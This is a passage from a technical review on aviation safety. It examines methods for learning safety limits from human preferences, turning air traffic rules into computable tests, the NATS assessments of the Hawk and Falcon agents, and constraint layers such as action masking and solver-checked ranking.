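Even the stricter version would make unsafe behaviour less likely without forbidding it. In one group of tests, segments had 64 steps and β was 1. For an unsafe segment to reach p = 0.95, the policy has to make it about 19 times less likely than the average segment, relative to where training started. If that change is spread evenly over the 64 actions, each one becomes only about 4.5% less likely.

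Gong and colleagues prove that the average p on the training data is close to its average on new segments, with an error that shrinks as the data grow. They conclude that, with high confidence, a policy that is safe on the training data will stay safe in use. This conclusion goes further than the proof. The proof assumes that the new segments come from the same source as the training data, but a new policy's actions create different situations. The quantity in the proof also measures how well the policy sorts recorded segments, rather than how often it breaks a limit.

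In the main tests, a program supplied the labels for 38 DSRL tasks. PreSA's average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of them, compared with 17 for imitating only the segments labelled safe and 26 for a version of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that learns separate reward and cost models. PreSA's result is good for a method that never sees the true costs, since imitating complete safe runs, which requires them, also exceeded the limit in 7 tasks.

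The published figure averages results over three limits, so a task could count as safe even though the policy exceeded one of them. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, the average cost was 0.72 times the limit, which is comfortably safe by this standard. But the drone exceeded the strictest limit, with a cost of 1.34 times the limit of 10, compared with 0.55 times the limit of 20 and 0.29 times the limit of 40. Those are total costs of about 13, 11 and 12, so the drone behaved much the same whichever limit it had trained for.

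In a smaller test with simulated cars, people supplied the labels, and human evaluators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. PreSA drove safely in 87% of runs through an intersection and 83% of U-turns, compared with 80% and 73% for a policy trained on a single overall preference. The results favour collecting safety labels separately, but with roughly 30 runs per task, the difference could be due to chance. PreSA was also unsafe in about one run in seven, which matters more for a hard rule.

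Wrong safety labels weaken the limit. When Gong and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, the cost on the circling-drone task rose from 0.72 to 1.20 times the limit. With 30% flipped, two of the four tasks they tested exceeded the limit. Random errors at least partly cancel out, but if a display fails to show that an area is active, every rater will make the same mistake, and more labels will reinforce it.

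On eight tasks, deleting every comparison in which the preferred segment or both segments were unsafe raised PreSA's average cost from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit and cut its average reward from 0.41 to 0.05. Gong and colleagues conclude that comparisons between unsafe segments still contain useful information about the task. The deletions may also have left too little data, since about four in five segments were unsafe on some tasks.

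### A limit that everyone is assumed to share

Both of those methods need a person or program to identify what is safe. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover a limit from ordinary preferences without safety labels. They reason that users may want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour. In their model, each user's reward is a personal part plus a shared part, which is −K for any unsafe action and zero otherwise.

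If K is large enough, the shared part always outweighs the personal part. Let R be the largest reward or penalty that the personal part can give at one step. The personal parts of two L-step segments can then differ by at most 2LR. If K is greater than 2LR, a single unsafe action outweighs any possible personal gain, so every user prefers every safe segment to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, a reward model will then also rank every safe segment above every unsafe one.

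The experiments don't meet this condition. Lin and Brown set K to 10, because larger values made it harder for their agents to explore. In one task, a ball must run at a target speed between two walls that it can pass through but shouldn't. Each step earns up to 1, and segments have 64 steps, so the theorem requires K to be above 128. For a user who wants a speed of 5, a segment at that speed with five steps outside the walls scores 64 − 50 = 14. A safe segment in which the ball stands still scores about 5, so this user will usually prefer the unsafe one.

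The agents still learned to stay between the walls, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary. The required K grows with the length of the segment because small gains add up, which is a concern for aviation. A controller who would never accept a breach to save ten seconds might be less strict about one that saves ten minutes. The assumption also fails if the whole group regards a dangerous practice as normal, as seems to have happened with close passes near Reagan National Airport.

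Adding the learned reward to a new task's reward didn't work reliably, because the learned reward includes the users' personal goals as well as the shared limit. If one group supplies most of the comparisons, its goals dominate. Lin and Brown sort the comparisons into clusters with similar goals and train a separate policy, or skill, for each. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step. This policy receives only the new task's reward, so any safety has to come from the skills.

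Across six simulated tasks, agents trained with the two versions of this method had 2% to 3% of the violations of an agent that ignored safety, and earned 92% to 93% of the reward of an agent that knew the true limit. In three of the tasks, violations fell to zero or nearly zero. In the hardest task, steering around randomly placed hazards, one version still had 17% of the unsafe agent's violations. Learning from preferences about safety alone worked slightly better on average than either version, so developers should probably ask about safety directly when they can.

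Lin and Brown prove that combining skills is safe if each one is optimal and the data are unlimited. They also show that when skills are not optimal, the expected number of violations is at most m · δ/K, where m is the number of skill segments in a run and δ is the largest shortfall in reward. With K = 10, a shortfall of 1 and 20 segments, the bound is an average of two violations per run.

The proof also requires that a safe continuation still exist at every switch, which may not hold in traffic. For example, one skill might pass other aircraft on the left and another on the right, and each would be safe if used throughout. But an aircraft that alternates between them flies nearly straight ahead until neither turn is sharp enough to pass safely. Lin and Brown point out a related problem with limits on total cost. If one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs it at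 the second, each stays within a total limit of 1, but switching between them can incur 2.

When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preference labels, safety got worse while performance on the task hardly changed. A team monitoring only delays and fuel could easily miss such a decline. A program generated all the labels, and Lin and Brown leave open whether real people's preferences contain a shared limit clear enough to learn.

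### Writing the rule and learning only the weights

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025), by contrast, an expert writes the rules as a formula, and people's preferences determine only how to rank the behaviour that satisfies it.

The formula uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Two of the limits from earlier would read

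always (distance to traffic − 5 ≥ 0) and always (distance to restricted area − 3 ≥ 0)

Each inequality has a margin, which is positive when the aircraft meets the requirement and negative otherwise. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' margins. "Eventually" and "or" take the largest. The result is one number, called robustness, whose sign shows whether the whole flight satisfied the formula.

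The weighted version multiplies each part by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. Different moments can also have different weights. For the two limits above, with one weight each,

score = min( w₁ · traffic margin, w₂ · area margin )

Here are three invented routes under two sets of weights:

| Route | Traffic margin | Area margin | Score, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 | Score, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10 |
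|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 miles from traffic, 3.5 from the area | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B: 6 miles from traffic, 5 from the area | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 15 miles from traffic, 2.9 from the area | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

The weights decide whether A or B ranks first, but no positive weights can rank C above either of them. Rule-satisfying behaviour outranks rule-breaking behaviour for every choice of positive weights, because neither multiplying by a positive number nor choosing the smallest or largest result changes a sign. If a controller prefers C to B, the method can't fit that comparison and counts it as an error.

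Karagulle and colleagues look for the weights that put the most comparisons in the right order. Multiplying unknown weights together makes this hard to solve exactly, so they take logarithms, which turn products into sums. Negative margins have no logarithm, so the team first removes every part of the calculation whose sign differs from the final score's, since those parts can't affect the result under any weights. For behaviour that breaks the rules, only negative margins remain, so they use absolute values and reverse the order. A standard solver can then search for the best weights.

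The guarantee applies to the ranking, so the system must still pick the top-ranked route. If it sampled between B and C in proportion to the exponential of their scores, with both weights at 1, it would choose the unlawful route 25% of the time. The candidates must also include at least one lawful route. If every option breaks a rule, the learned weights determine which breach ranks as least bad, so preferences about comfortable margins could determine whether the system chooses a loss of separation or an incursion into closed airspace.

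In the robotics test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding a forbidden square and staying within the map. Karagulle and colleagues generated five pairs of routes and learned weights from an original set of preferences, the same set with one answer flipped, and the same set with every answer flipped. Each set produced a different route, so even one changed answer affected the weights. But a planner had generated all the example routes from the formula, so they presumably all satisfied it. The test therefore did not cover the case where the proof matters most, in which someone prefers a forbidden route.

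The Formula 1 test used the method to rank race performances and involved no safety rule. The formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and predicted the finishing order in 2025. When they included cars that failed to start or finish, the model put 85.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 78.8% for weights found by random search. Without those cars, the model scored 81.7% and random search 82.5%, so the model's better fit to past races didn't improve its prediction.

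Leaving lap times out of the formula had a much larger effect. With the non-finishers included, accuracy on the 2025 race fell from 85.3% to 64.7%, even though the fit to earlier races improved. Learning can adjust only the parts of the formula that the expert wrote down. The equivalent mistake in an air traffic system would be to omit a restricted area, and a route through that area could then rank first with a positive score.

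### What each method guarantees

| Method | What the limit applies to | Effect of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained process with known costs and a limit above zero | Average cost over many runs | None, because engineers define the cost |
| PREFINE | No enforced limit; training lowers average cost | Unsafe actions become examples to imitate |
| PreSA | Average score on recorded segments | The limit itself moves |
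| Skills from crowd preferences | Every action, but only with optimal skills, unlimited data and a safe way out | The skills become less safe |
| Weighted temporal logic | Every route, if the formula is right and the system picks the top-ranked one | Only the order among lawful routes, or among unlawful ones, changes |

Only the last method prevents raters' judgements from changing a hard rule, because it does not learn the rule from them. This loses little for most aviation limits, because the regulations already state them. For example, they already give the 3-mile distance around a restricted area, and learning it from labels could at best approximate that number.

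Learned limits are more useful where the regulations give no number, as with "well clear" in the American right-of-way rule. Pilots' and controllers' safety labels could show which encounters they consider well clear, how much they disagree, and whether their judgements depend on speed or visibility. Engineers and regulators could then choose a threshold and write it into the formula, where later preferences can't change it.

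## Can aviation rules be turned into tests that a computer can run?

Some rules translate into tests almost word for word. A program can check whether two aircraft are at least 5 nautical miles apart, or whether a flight crosses the sector boundary at the level the two controllers agreed. Other requirements depend on where the aircraft will be several minutes from now, so the program must also predict their paths. A few duties, such as dealing with problems in a sensible order, have no agreed measure that a program could calculate.

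| Requirement | What a program needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep aircraft 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart | Their current positions | Late or inaccurate data |
| Hand over a flight at its agreed exit level | The agreement and the flight's height at the boundary | Keeping the agreement up to date |
| Stay well clear of other aircraft | Positions, speeds and a set of thresholds | The regulation gives no thresholds |
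| Ensure separation | Every plausible path if nobody gives another instruction | Deciding what is plausible |
| Deal with tasks in an appropriate order | What a competent controller would have done | No agreed measure |

Even the distance test involves a little prediction. In the training exercises that *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reproduces, the radar picture updates every six seconds. Two airliners flying towards each other, both at 450 knots, get 1.5 nautical miles closer in that time, so a program has to estimate their positions between updates.

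### How "well clear" became a formula

The American right-of-way rule does not specify a distance for "well clear". Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, suspect that the omission was intentional, because it leaves room for the pilot's judgement. A drone has no pilot on board to exercise that judgement, and nobody can measure how often it fails to stay well clear until someone defines the term.

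An FAA-sponsored workshop had already defined aircraft as well clear if they stay far enough apart not to set off a collision avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues object that this meaning would change with each new collision avoidance system, so they define the boundary by risk instead. Using a statistical model based on a year of American radar data, they simulated ten million pairs of aircraft that started about 3 miles apart and took no avoiding action. For each relative position, they calculated how many of the pairs that passed through it went on to a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

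When the other aircraft was 4,000 feet straight ahead at the same height, the risk was 10%. The 5% boundary extended about 8,000 feet ahead but only about 200 feet above. The simulation can produce a boundary for any percentage, but someone still has to decide which percentage is acceptable, and the regulation contains no guidance on that.

Muñoz (2015), in *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems*, sets out the formula that NASA used, with thresholds from a research panel. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when

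[ r < 4,000 ft or ( d < 4,000 ft and τ < 35 s ) ] and h < 450 ft

Here r is their current horizontal distance, d is the horizontal distance at their closest point of approach if both fly straight on, and h is their difference in height. The remaining term, modified tau, measures how much time is left:

τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r · c)

where c is the speed at which r is shrinking. At long range τ is close to r/c, and it falls to zero as the distance reaches 4,000 feet. The full formula also has a vertical time threshold, but the panel set it to zero, so vertical speed has no effect on the result.

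The time term makes the boundary depend on closing speed. Two aircraft on a collision course at the same height stop being well clear at 3.1 nautical miles if they are closing head-on at 300 knots, but at about 4,600 feet (0.8 nautical miles) if one is overtaking the other by only 20 knots. If they would pass 4,500 feet apart by flying straight, they stay well clear at any closing speed.

Writing the rule as mathematics also exposed bad definitions. NASA's researchers proposed that a definition should always give both aircraft the same result, and that two aircraft flying straight should lose well-clear status at most once, so that an alert would not switch off and on again. They also wanted the protected volume to be larger than the one that triggers TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. The panel accepted these as necessary conditions, and they helped eliminate two of the three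 proposed definitions. Collecting more pilots' ratings probably would not have revealed the same faults.

NASA built the formula into DAIDALUS, an open-source program for unmanned aircraft. DAIDALUS predicts whether the aircraft will lose well-clear status within a set time, and calculates which headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes would prevent this. If none would, it calculates manoeuvres that restore well-clear status quickly. NASA specified and verified the core algorithms in PVS, a system for computer-checked proofs. The proofs show that the algorithms correctly calculate what the formula defines, but not that 4,000 feet is the right distance.

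### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the same result for both aircraft, but the right-of-way rule usually requires only one of them to give way. DAIDALUS can suggest the conflict-free turn closest to the aircraft's current direction. In a head-on encounter, that might be a left turn, whereas the rule requires both aircraft to turn right. DAIDALUS also calculates turns to each side separately, so someone could write another program to choose the lawful one.

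DAIDALUS also assumes that other aircraft will not manoeuvre, and it keeps no record of their earlier positions. A pilot who has watched another aircraft turn for the past minute would probably expect the turn to continue. NASA describes the default settings as a reference for an ideal algorithm with perfect information. Other settings enlarge the protected volume to allow for sensor errors. Weibel and colleagues omit wake turbulence from their risk calculations, though they say a complete definition would have to include it.

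The thresholds also depend on the type of aircraft. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) still uses 4,000 feet, 35 seconds and 450 feet for en-route aircraft. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) gives a horizontal distance of 2,000 feet for small drones. An aircraft that passes another at the same height and 3,000 feet away can therefore be well clear under one standard but not the other. The 2023 paper also notes that the standards concentrate on the avoiding manoeuvre and do not cover what happens afterwards, such as how the drone returns to its route.

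The formula is still a reasonable translation despite these omissions. Engineers can test a drone against it millions of times and get the same verdict each time, which the original phrase doesn't allow. But a drone that passes may still violate the regulation because of what the formula leaves out.

### From a regulation to 39 practical objectives

A controller's duties are much harder to reduce to one formula. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, therefore started from the exercises that human trainees must pass. Carvell and colleagues call their version Machine Basic Training and trace its content to the law.

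That law is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. It sets a pass mark of 75% for written exams but none for the practical assessment, which trainees pass by consistently performing as required and showing the behaviour needed for safe operations. The regulation lists 13 performance objectives, including "applying separation", which a program could check by measuring distances, and "detecting potential conflicts", which it could check by comparing the trainee's actions with a prediction. "Appreciating priority of actions" and "choosing appropriate separation methods" need an assessor.

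The CAA's *Air Traffic Controllers* (CAP 794, 2020) adds British content to the regulation, such as the UK's own wake turbulence categories. For the later course in area control, it requires assessments of at least 35 minutes that build up to 11 aircraft on the frequency, with four conflicts at least once. These figures set the difficulty of the exercise but don't define a good answer, so they aren't enough for a computable standard.

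NATS then uses an internal index to map the requirements onto its own course, matching each objective to a method of teaching and assessment. Practical exercises can measure 39 of the objectives. Written and oral exams cover others, including aviation law. Over 15 workshops, controllers and instructors identified more specific behaviours that a machine should show. Their published list has 64 entries, of which 22 are out of scope and three are only partly in scope.

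Most of the excluded behaviours concern radio work or coordination with colleagues, which would have complicated the agents' design without testing how well they control traffic. But the workshops also excluded the use of correct flight levels for eastbound and westbound aircraft, which is one of the easiest rules to program. An agent could therefore pass the assessment without anyone checking that it follows this rule.

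### Testing Hawk and Falcon

Neither Hawk nor Falcon learned from preferences. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, talking to instructors and studying the training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set is meant to shorten routes and reduce time below cruising level.

Falcon represents each flight as a series of waypoints and flight levels, then improves the plan with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm generates many variations, keeps the better ones and varies those again.

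Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that NATS withholds from trainees until the exam. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent on four levels from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and gave a final grade for each competency, without a fixed pass mark. A small isolated mistake would probably not lead to a fail, but a repeated one might, and a single safety error often lowered a run's grade severely. Candidates must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

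| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Coordination is the clearest success for a computable rule, because Falcon passed with exit levels as constraints and Hawk at first failed without such constraints. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the agents differ in many other ways. Constraints also weren't the only possible remedy, as Hawk's developers revised its rules to give exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft met its agreed level. Still, exit levels suit constraints very well, because the target is a known number and the program can check whether a plan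 reaches it.

Falcon also searched for safe plans but failed on safety, so including safety in the problem was not enough. Presumably its definition of a safe plan was narrower than the instructors'.

The grades are unlikely to reflect only one instructor's opinion. When seven instructors independently graded the same 19 runs, their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 1 means they all ranked the runs identically. This adds little to the average rank correlation of 0.59, because either figure can be calculated from the other. With seven raters, a W of 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.58. More usefully, the instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on human trainees, so unfamiliar machine behaviour did not make their judgements noticeably less consistent.

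### Failing on safety without a loss of separation

The assessor failed both agents on safety although neither had lost separation. Some of their clearances were safe only if the flight went as predicted or the agent stepped in again later. The assessor also noted that Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and then tried to correct it with new headings.

An invented example shows the difference. The pilot of an aircraft at flight level 300 asks to climb to 370. Another aircraft is level at 350, and their paths will cross in four minutes. At 2,000 feet per minute, the first aircraft will reach level 360 in three minutes, so a clearance straight to 370 should keep them separated. But if it climbs at only 1,400 feet per minute, it will be 600 feet above the other aircraft when they cross. A controller who ensures separation would clear it to level 340 first. It will then stay at least 1,000 feet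 below the other aircraft however slowly it climbs, even if the radio fails.

If the aircraft climbs as expected, both clearances keep the two aircraft separated. The direct climb burns less fuel and saves the controller an instruction, so a rater who sees only the completed flights may well prefer it. Preference-based fine-tuning would then make it more common, as with the 10-degree turn. To label the clearances correctly, raters must consider how the flights could have gone differently, as the NATS instructors evidently did.

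### Calculating ensured separation

A program can consider those flights too, if it simulates them. A clearance ensures separation when

for every scenario w in W and every moment t in the next 15 minutes, the aircraft are at least 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart

where nobody gives a further instruction and W is a set of possible winds, climb rates and pilot delays. In the example, the clearance to level 370 fails if W includes a climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The clearance to 340 passes whatever climb rates W includes.

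*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mallard that simulates the planned traffic up to an hour ahead. It also simulates what would happen if the wind changed, pilots responded late or the radio failed, including 15 minutes with no further instructions. When it finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions from a list and simulates the whole sector again after each one to check for new conflicts elsewhere.

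Choosing W is the hard part. If it includes the slowest climb on record, the test will reject many clearances that instructors would accept, but if it covers only typical flights, the test will pass some that they would fail. Carvell and colleagues describe plans that stay safe whatever the weather, the pilot's response time or any other "relevant" uncertainty, which still leaves open what to include.

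Recorded flights can help to set the limits. Bluebird's simulator learns from past radar data how much real flights vary, and it can generate either many plausible paths for the same clearance or a single best prediction. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* tested the single prediction on a week of descending Boeing 737-800s. The average error in the descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. But an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still make the predicted height wrong by more than 1,100 feet, so a test that relied on one predicted path could pass a clearance that leads to a loss of vertical separation.

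Mallard reduces the sideways uncertainty by working only in airspace with fixed lanes. The outer lanes of each route are 7 miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in those two lanes. Kent and colleagues treat this as a guarantee, but the underlying navigation standard requires 1-mile accuracy for only 95% of the flight time, so W must also include occasional larger deviations.

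There is little evidence so far about how well the test works. Kent and colleagues report encouraging reviews by controllers and early tests on a few of the training exercises, but no failure rates. A useful next step would be to apply the test to the 19 runs that at least seven instructors graded. If it flagged the same clearances as the instructors, W would be about right. If it missed some, the instructors' comments would show which possibilities to add.

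### Could a model learn from instructors' grades?

Expert grades are the obvious source of training data for duties that are hard to write as formulas, because people can often grade behaviour they cannot define. Kent and colleagues note that an optimiser can handle hard limits such as sector boundaries, but that controllers' style preferences are very difficult to put into a cost function. Controllers expect tidy headings and familiar patterns, whereas optimisers often produce paths that look erratic and are awkward to give over the radio. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) makes a similar point about fast-jet pilots, whose preferences are largely tacit.

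The grades are reliable enough to be informative, particularly when averaged. Individual instructors' grades correlate at 0.59, which by a standard formula gives a seven-instructor average a reliability of about 0.91. But having seven instructors watch a half-hour run takes three and a half hours of their combined time, and the 19 runs took at least 66 hours. One instructor would need 500 hours to grade 1,000 of the NATS exercises, whereas the annotator of the aerobatic drone labelled 1,000 pairs of short clips in under five hours.

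A learned reward model could grade runs that no instructor has watched, allowing more training from the same instructor hours. The simulator can run a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so it can produce about 50 half-hour runs in the time an instructor takes to watch one. The model being trained would then learn almost entirely from predicted grades, and might learn behaviour that the reward model overrates.

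A grade for a whole run also makes it hard to tell what to change. An agent may issue dozens of instructions in half an hour, and a grade of "partly achieved" for planning doesn't show which ones were bad. The written comments are far more informative. After the first round, the assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to know about conflicting traffic but made only short-term plans. Its developers read the comments and changed its rules so that it found conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and its planning became satisfactory. For a model to learn directly from the grades, without developers interpreting comments, instructors should at least mark when each problem began.

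Grades also partly reflect familiarity. In the first round, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to its more recognisable techniques. Familiar control has some value, since colleagues need to anticipate what an agent will do. But a model trained on these grades might learn to avoid safe solutions just because instructors don't teach them. *Reward Learning with Trees* suggests learning a separate, readable reward function for each expert, which would help to reveal individual biases but not those that all the experts share.

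Rare failures are a more serious gap. Each agent's assessment covered 90 minutes of traffic. That may be enough for an instructor to recognise poor technique, but it provides almost no information about an error that occurs once in 10,000 advisories. An agent also cannot learn from the grades anything that the exercises leave out, such as the eastbound and westbound levels.

The NATS assessor requires a satisfactory grade in every competency, so excellent planning cannot make up for poor safety. If a developer added the four grades into one reward, a high planning grade could offset a low safety grade. Keeping the grades separate and requiring a minimum in each would be closer to the original standard.

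Carvell and colleagues plan to write numerical objectives and reward functions and train agents on those rather than directly on the grades. Experts would then judge the resulting behaviour. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), also from Project Bluebird, gives an example of such a reward. Its penalty for predicted separation is small when the distance is well above 5 miles and rises steeply as the distance approaches 5. This gives the agent useful warning before it reaches the limit, but the penalty is still one term in a weighted sum that also covers straying from the route, and the researchers chose the weights by trial and error. Engineers would also need the plain 5-mile test to find out whether the trained agent obeys the rule.

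Mallard could use controllers' preferences more narrowly. It keeps a ranked list of solutions for each type of conflict, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes, descending one of them or having one follow the other at a matched speed. Kent and colleagues propose showing controllers Mallard's solutions, asking them to accept each one or suggest an alternative, and using the answers to reorder or extend the list. Controllers could do this much faster than they could grade a half-hour run, and a mistaken answer would do less harm. If it moved a risky solution to the top of the list, Mallard would try that solution first, but would still have to simulate the result and find it safe before giving the instruction.

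## How does a constraint layer keep a learned suggestion inside the rules?

Mallard's simulation of each solution is a constraint layer. Such layers have four common designs. A layer can remove forbidden actions before the learned model chooses, limit the model to solutions that a conventional program has checked, replace the model's proposal with the nearest permitted action, or switch control to a simpler verified program.

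A constraint layer also makes retraining easier. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that engineers who verify a trained policy in advance must verify it again after every update. If they instead verify each action as the policy proposes it, they can keep the same checking program. This suits preference-based fine-tuning, which developers may repeat whenever they have new feedback.

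### Two aircraft and a restricted area

In this invented encounter, aircraft B flies east and aircraft A flies north, both at the same level and at 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). B is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and A is 44 miles from it. If neither turns, they will pass 2.8 miles apart in just over five minutes. The system can choose from five advisories for A, but the widest left turn among them would take A into an active restricted area.

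| Advisory for A | Closest approach | At least 5 miles from B? | Outside the area? | At least 7 miles from B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.8 miles | No | Yes | No |
| Turn right 10 degrees | 2.4 miles | No | Yes | No |
| Turn left 5 degrees | 5.4 miles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn left 15 degrees | 10.6 miles | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-mile rule removes the first two advisories, and the area limit removes the last. That leaves the 5-degree and 10-degree left turns, and preferences can decide between them. A controller who prefers small detours will probably want the 5-degree turn.

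These distances assume still air and an immediate, exact turn. A passes 4.9 miles from B if it turns 4 degrees instead of 5, or if the pilot begins the 5-degree turn a minute late. Adding a 2-mile margin for such errors raises the threshold to 7 miles, and only the 10-degree turn meets it. If the pilot begins that turn a minute late, A still passes 7.0 miles from B.

Preferences then can't affect the choice among these five advisories. A system that could suggest any heading would still have some choice, because the constraint layer would pass every left turn from about 8.1 degrees up to the edge of the restricted area, and every right turn of 19 degrees or more, which takes A in front of B. But the size of the margin now matters more than the controller's preference, and engineers have to justify it with evidence about winds and pilot delays rather than with ratings.

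### Checking that a safe continuation exists

An advisory can comply with the rules now and still lead to a position where every later option breaks one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an action as verified only if every state that could follow it obeys the rules and has at least one verified action.

If the aircraft start in a state that has a verified action, and the system takes only verified actions, the next state obeys the rules and also has a verified action. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the end of the period the check covers. The proof doesn't depend on the learned model, so the system would obey the rules even if the model chose at random.

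The safety guarantee holds only if the check never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. Its model of the traffic therefore has to include everything the aircraft might do. The measured positions must also be correct to within known bounds, and the calculation has to finish in time. Krasowski adds that if disturbances have no upper limit, as when wind errors follow a bell curve, the guarantee can only be probabilistic.

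Some researchers weaken the requirement to "legal safety", under which a violation doesn't count if another vehicle made it unavoidable. This may be reasonable for a car that someone hits from behind, but it fits air traffic control poorly because the controller has to keep both aircraft apart, and the separation minimum applies whoever caused the problem.

### Masking forbidden actions

A model that chooses from a list first gives each option a score z, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Masking changes the scores before the conversion. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets out the two steps: set the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity, then recalculate the probabilities. For a permitted action y in situation x, the result is

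π_mask(y|x) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_k)

where the sum covers only the actions k in the feasible set F(x). Every other action gets exp(−∞), which is exactly zero.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the 5-degree left turn 45%, the 15-degree left turn 30%, the 10-degree left turn 15% and the other two advisories 5% each. A mask that enforces the 5-mile rule and the area limit leaves only the 5-degree turn, which rises to 75%, and the 10-degree turn, which rises to 25%. Masking preserves the model's learned preferences among the lawful options, so the smaller turn is still favoured three to one. With the 7-mile threshold, the 10-degree turn gets 100%.

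Developers can also apply the mask during training, so the model spends no time exploring forbidden actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that this gives a valid training signal. In its experiments, masking kept working well as the number of invalid actions grew, but penalising invalid actions did not, and agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

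Agents trained with a mask could still do useful things after the researchers removed it. This doesn't justify removing the mask from an air traffic system, because the model never tries masked actions and so gets no feedback on how bad they are.

Masking guarantees that the output is feasible if the program tests every option correctly and at least one passes. Testing time grows in proportion to the number of options. In the drone experiment by Sharifi and colleagues, the model had only three actions, so a mask would have needed three tests for each drone.

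A language model that writes its instructions freely is harder to mask, because it produces them a piece at a time. Aircraft A is flying north, so a 10-degree left turn puts it on heading 350 and a 5-degree left turn puts it on heading 355. After the model has written "turn left heading 35", adding a 0 gives a turn that meets the 7-mile threshold, and adding a 5 gives one that does not. The program has to work out which complete instructions each piece could lead to. Giving the model a numbered list of instructions and letting it choose a number is simpler.

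The list of allowed actions must also contain good options. Krasowski and colleagues describe a comparison on automated driving in which a masked agent reached its goal less often than one using projection, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions. None of the 47 studies they reviewed had applied masking to aerial vehicles.

### Ranking solutions that a solver has checked

A conventional solver can search for ways to resolve a conflict and discard any that break a rule, leaving the learned model only to rank the rest. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki et al., 2025) proposes this for sectors with one controller instead of the usual two. Existing solvers optimise a fixed formula, which can't follow a controller's changing preferences, so the researchers express those preferences as written rules that a language model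 applies to the solver's output.

Berro, Stefani and Christensen (2026) released a prototype, DLR's *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*. Its demonstration puts two simulated aircraft on a collision course. The software detects the conflict and generates solutions. A language model filters them by one set of written rules and sorts them by another, and the software schedules the commands for the top solution.

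In the worked example, the solver would send the language model the 5-degree and 10-degree left turns. The model might misinterpret the controller and pick the wrong one, but both are lawful. To guarantee that the issued instruction is lawful, the software must use the solver's own copy, because the language model could change a heading if it rewrote the instruction.

The guarantee covers only the rules that the solver enforces. If the solver checks separation but the closed area appears only in the written rules, keeping A out of that area depends on the language model reading those rules correctly. Berro and colleagues found that the model succeeded in most of their synthetic test cases, but not all. DLR tested the system with two versions of Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Even so, the airspace limits belong in the solver, where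 the ranking can't override them. The written rules can then hold preferences such as "turn the aircraft behind", and a mistake in applying them would at worst discard every lawful solution.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* also supports giving the language model a smaller role. In its tests the largest open model did worst, so size alone did not help. The paper recommends keeping current models outside the control loop and using them for work such as drafting routine transmissions. Ranking checked solutions puts a model somewhat closer to control than drafting does, but a wrong decision does much less harm than it would if the model wrote the instructions.

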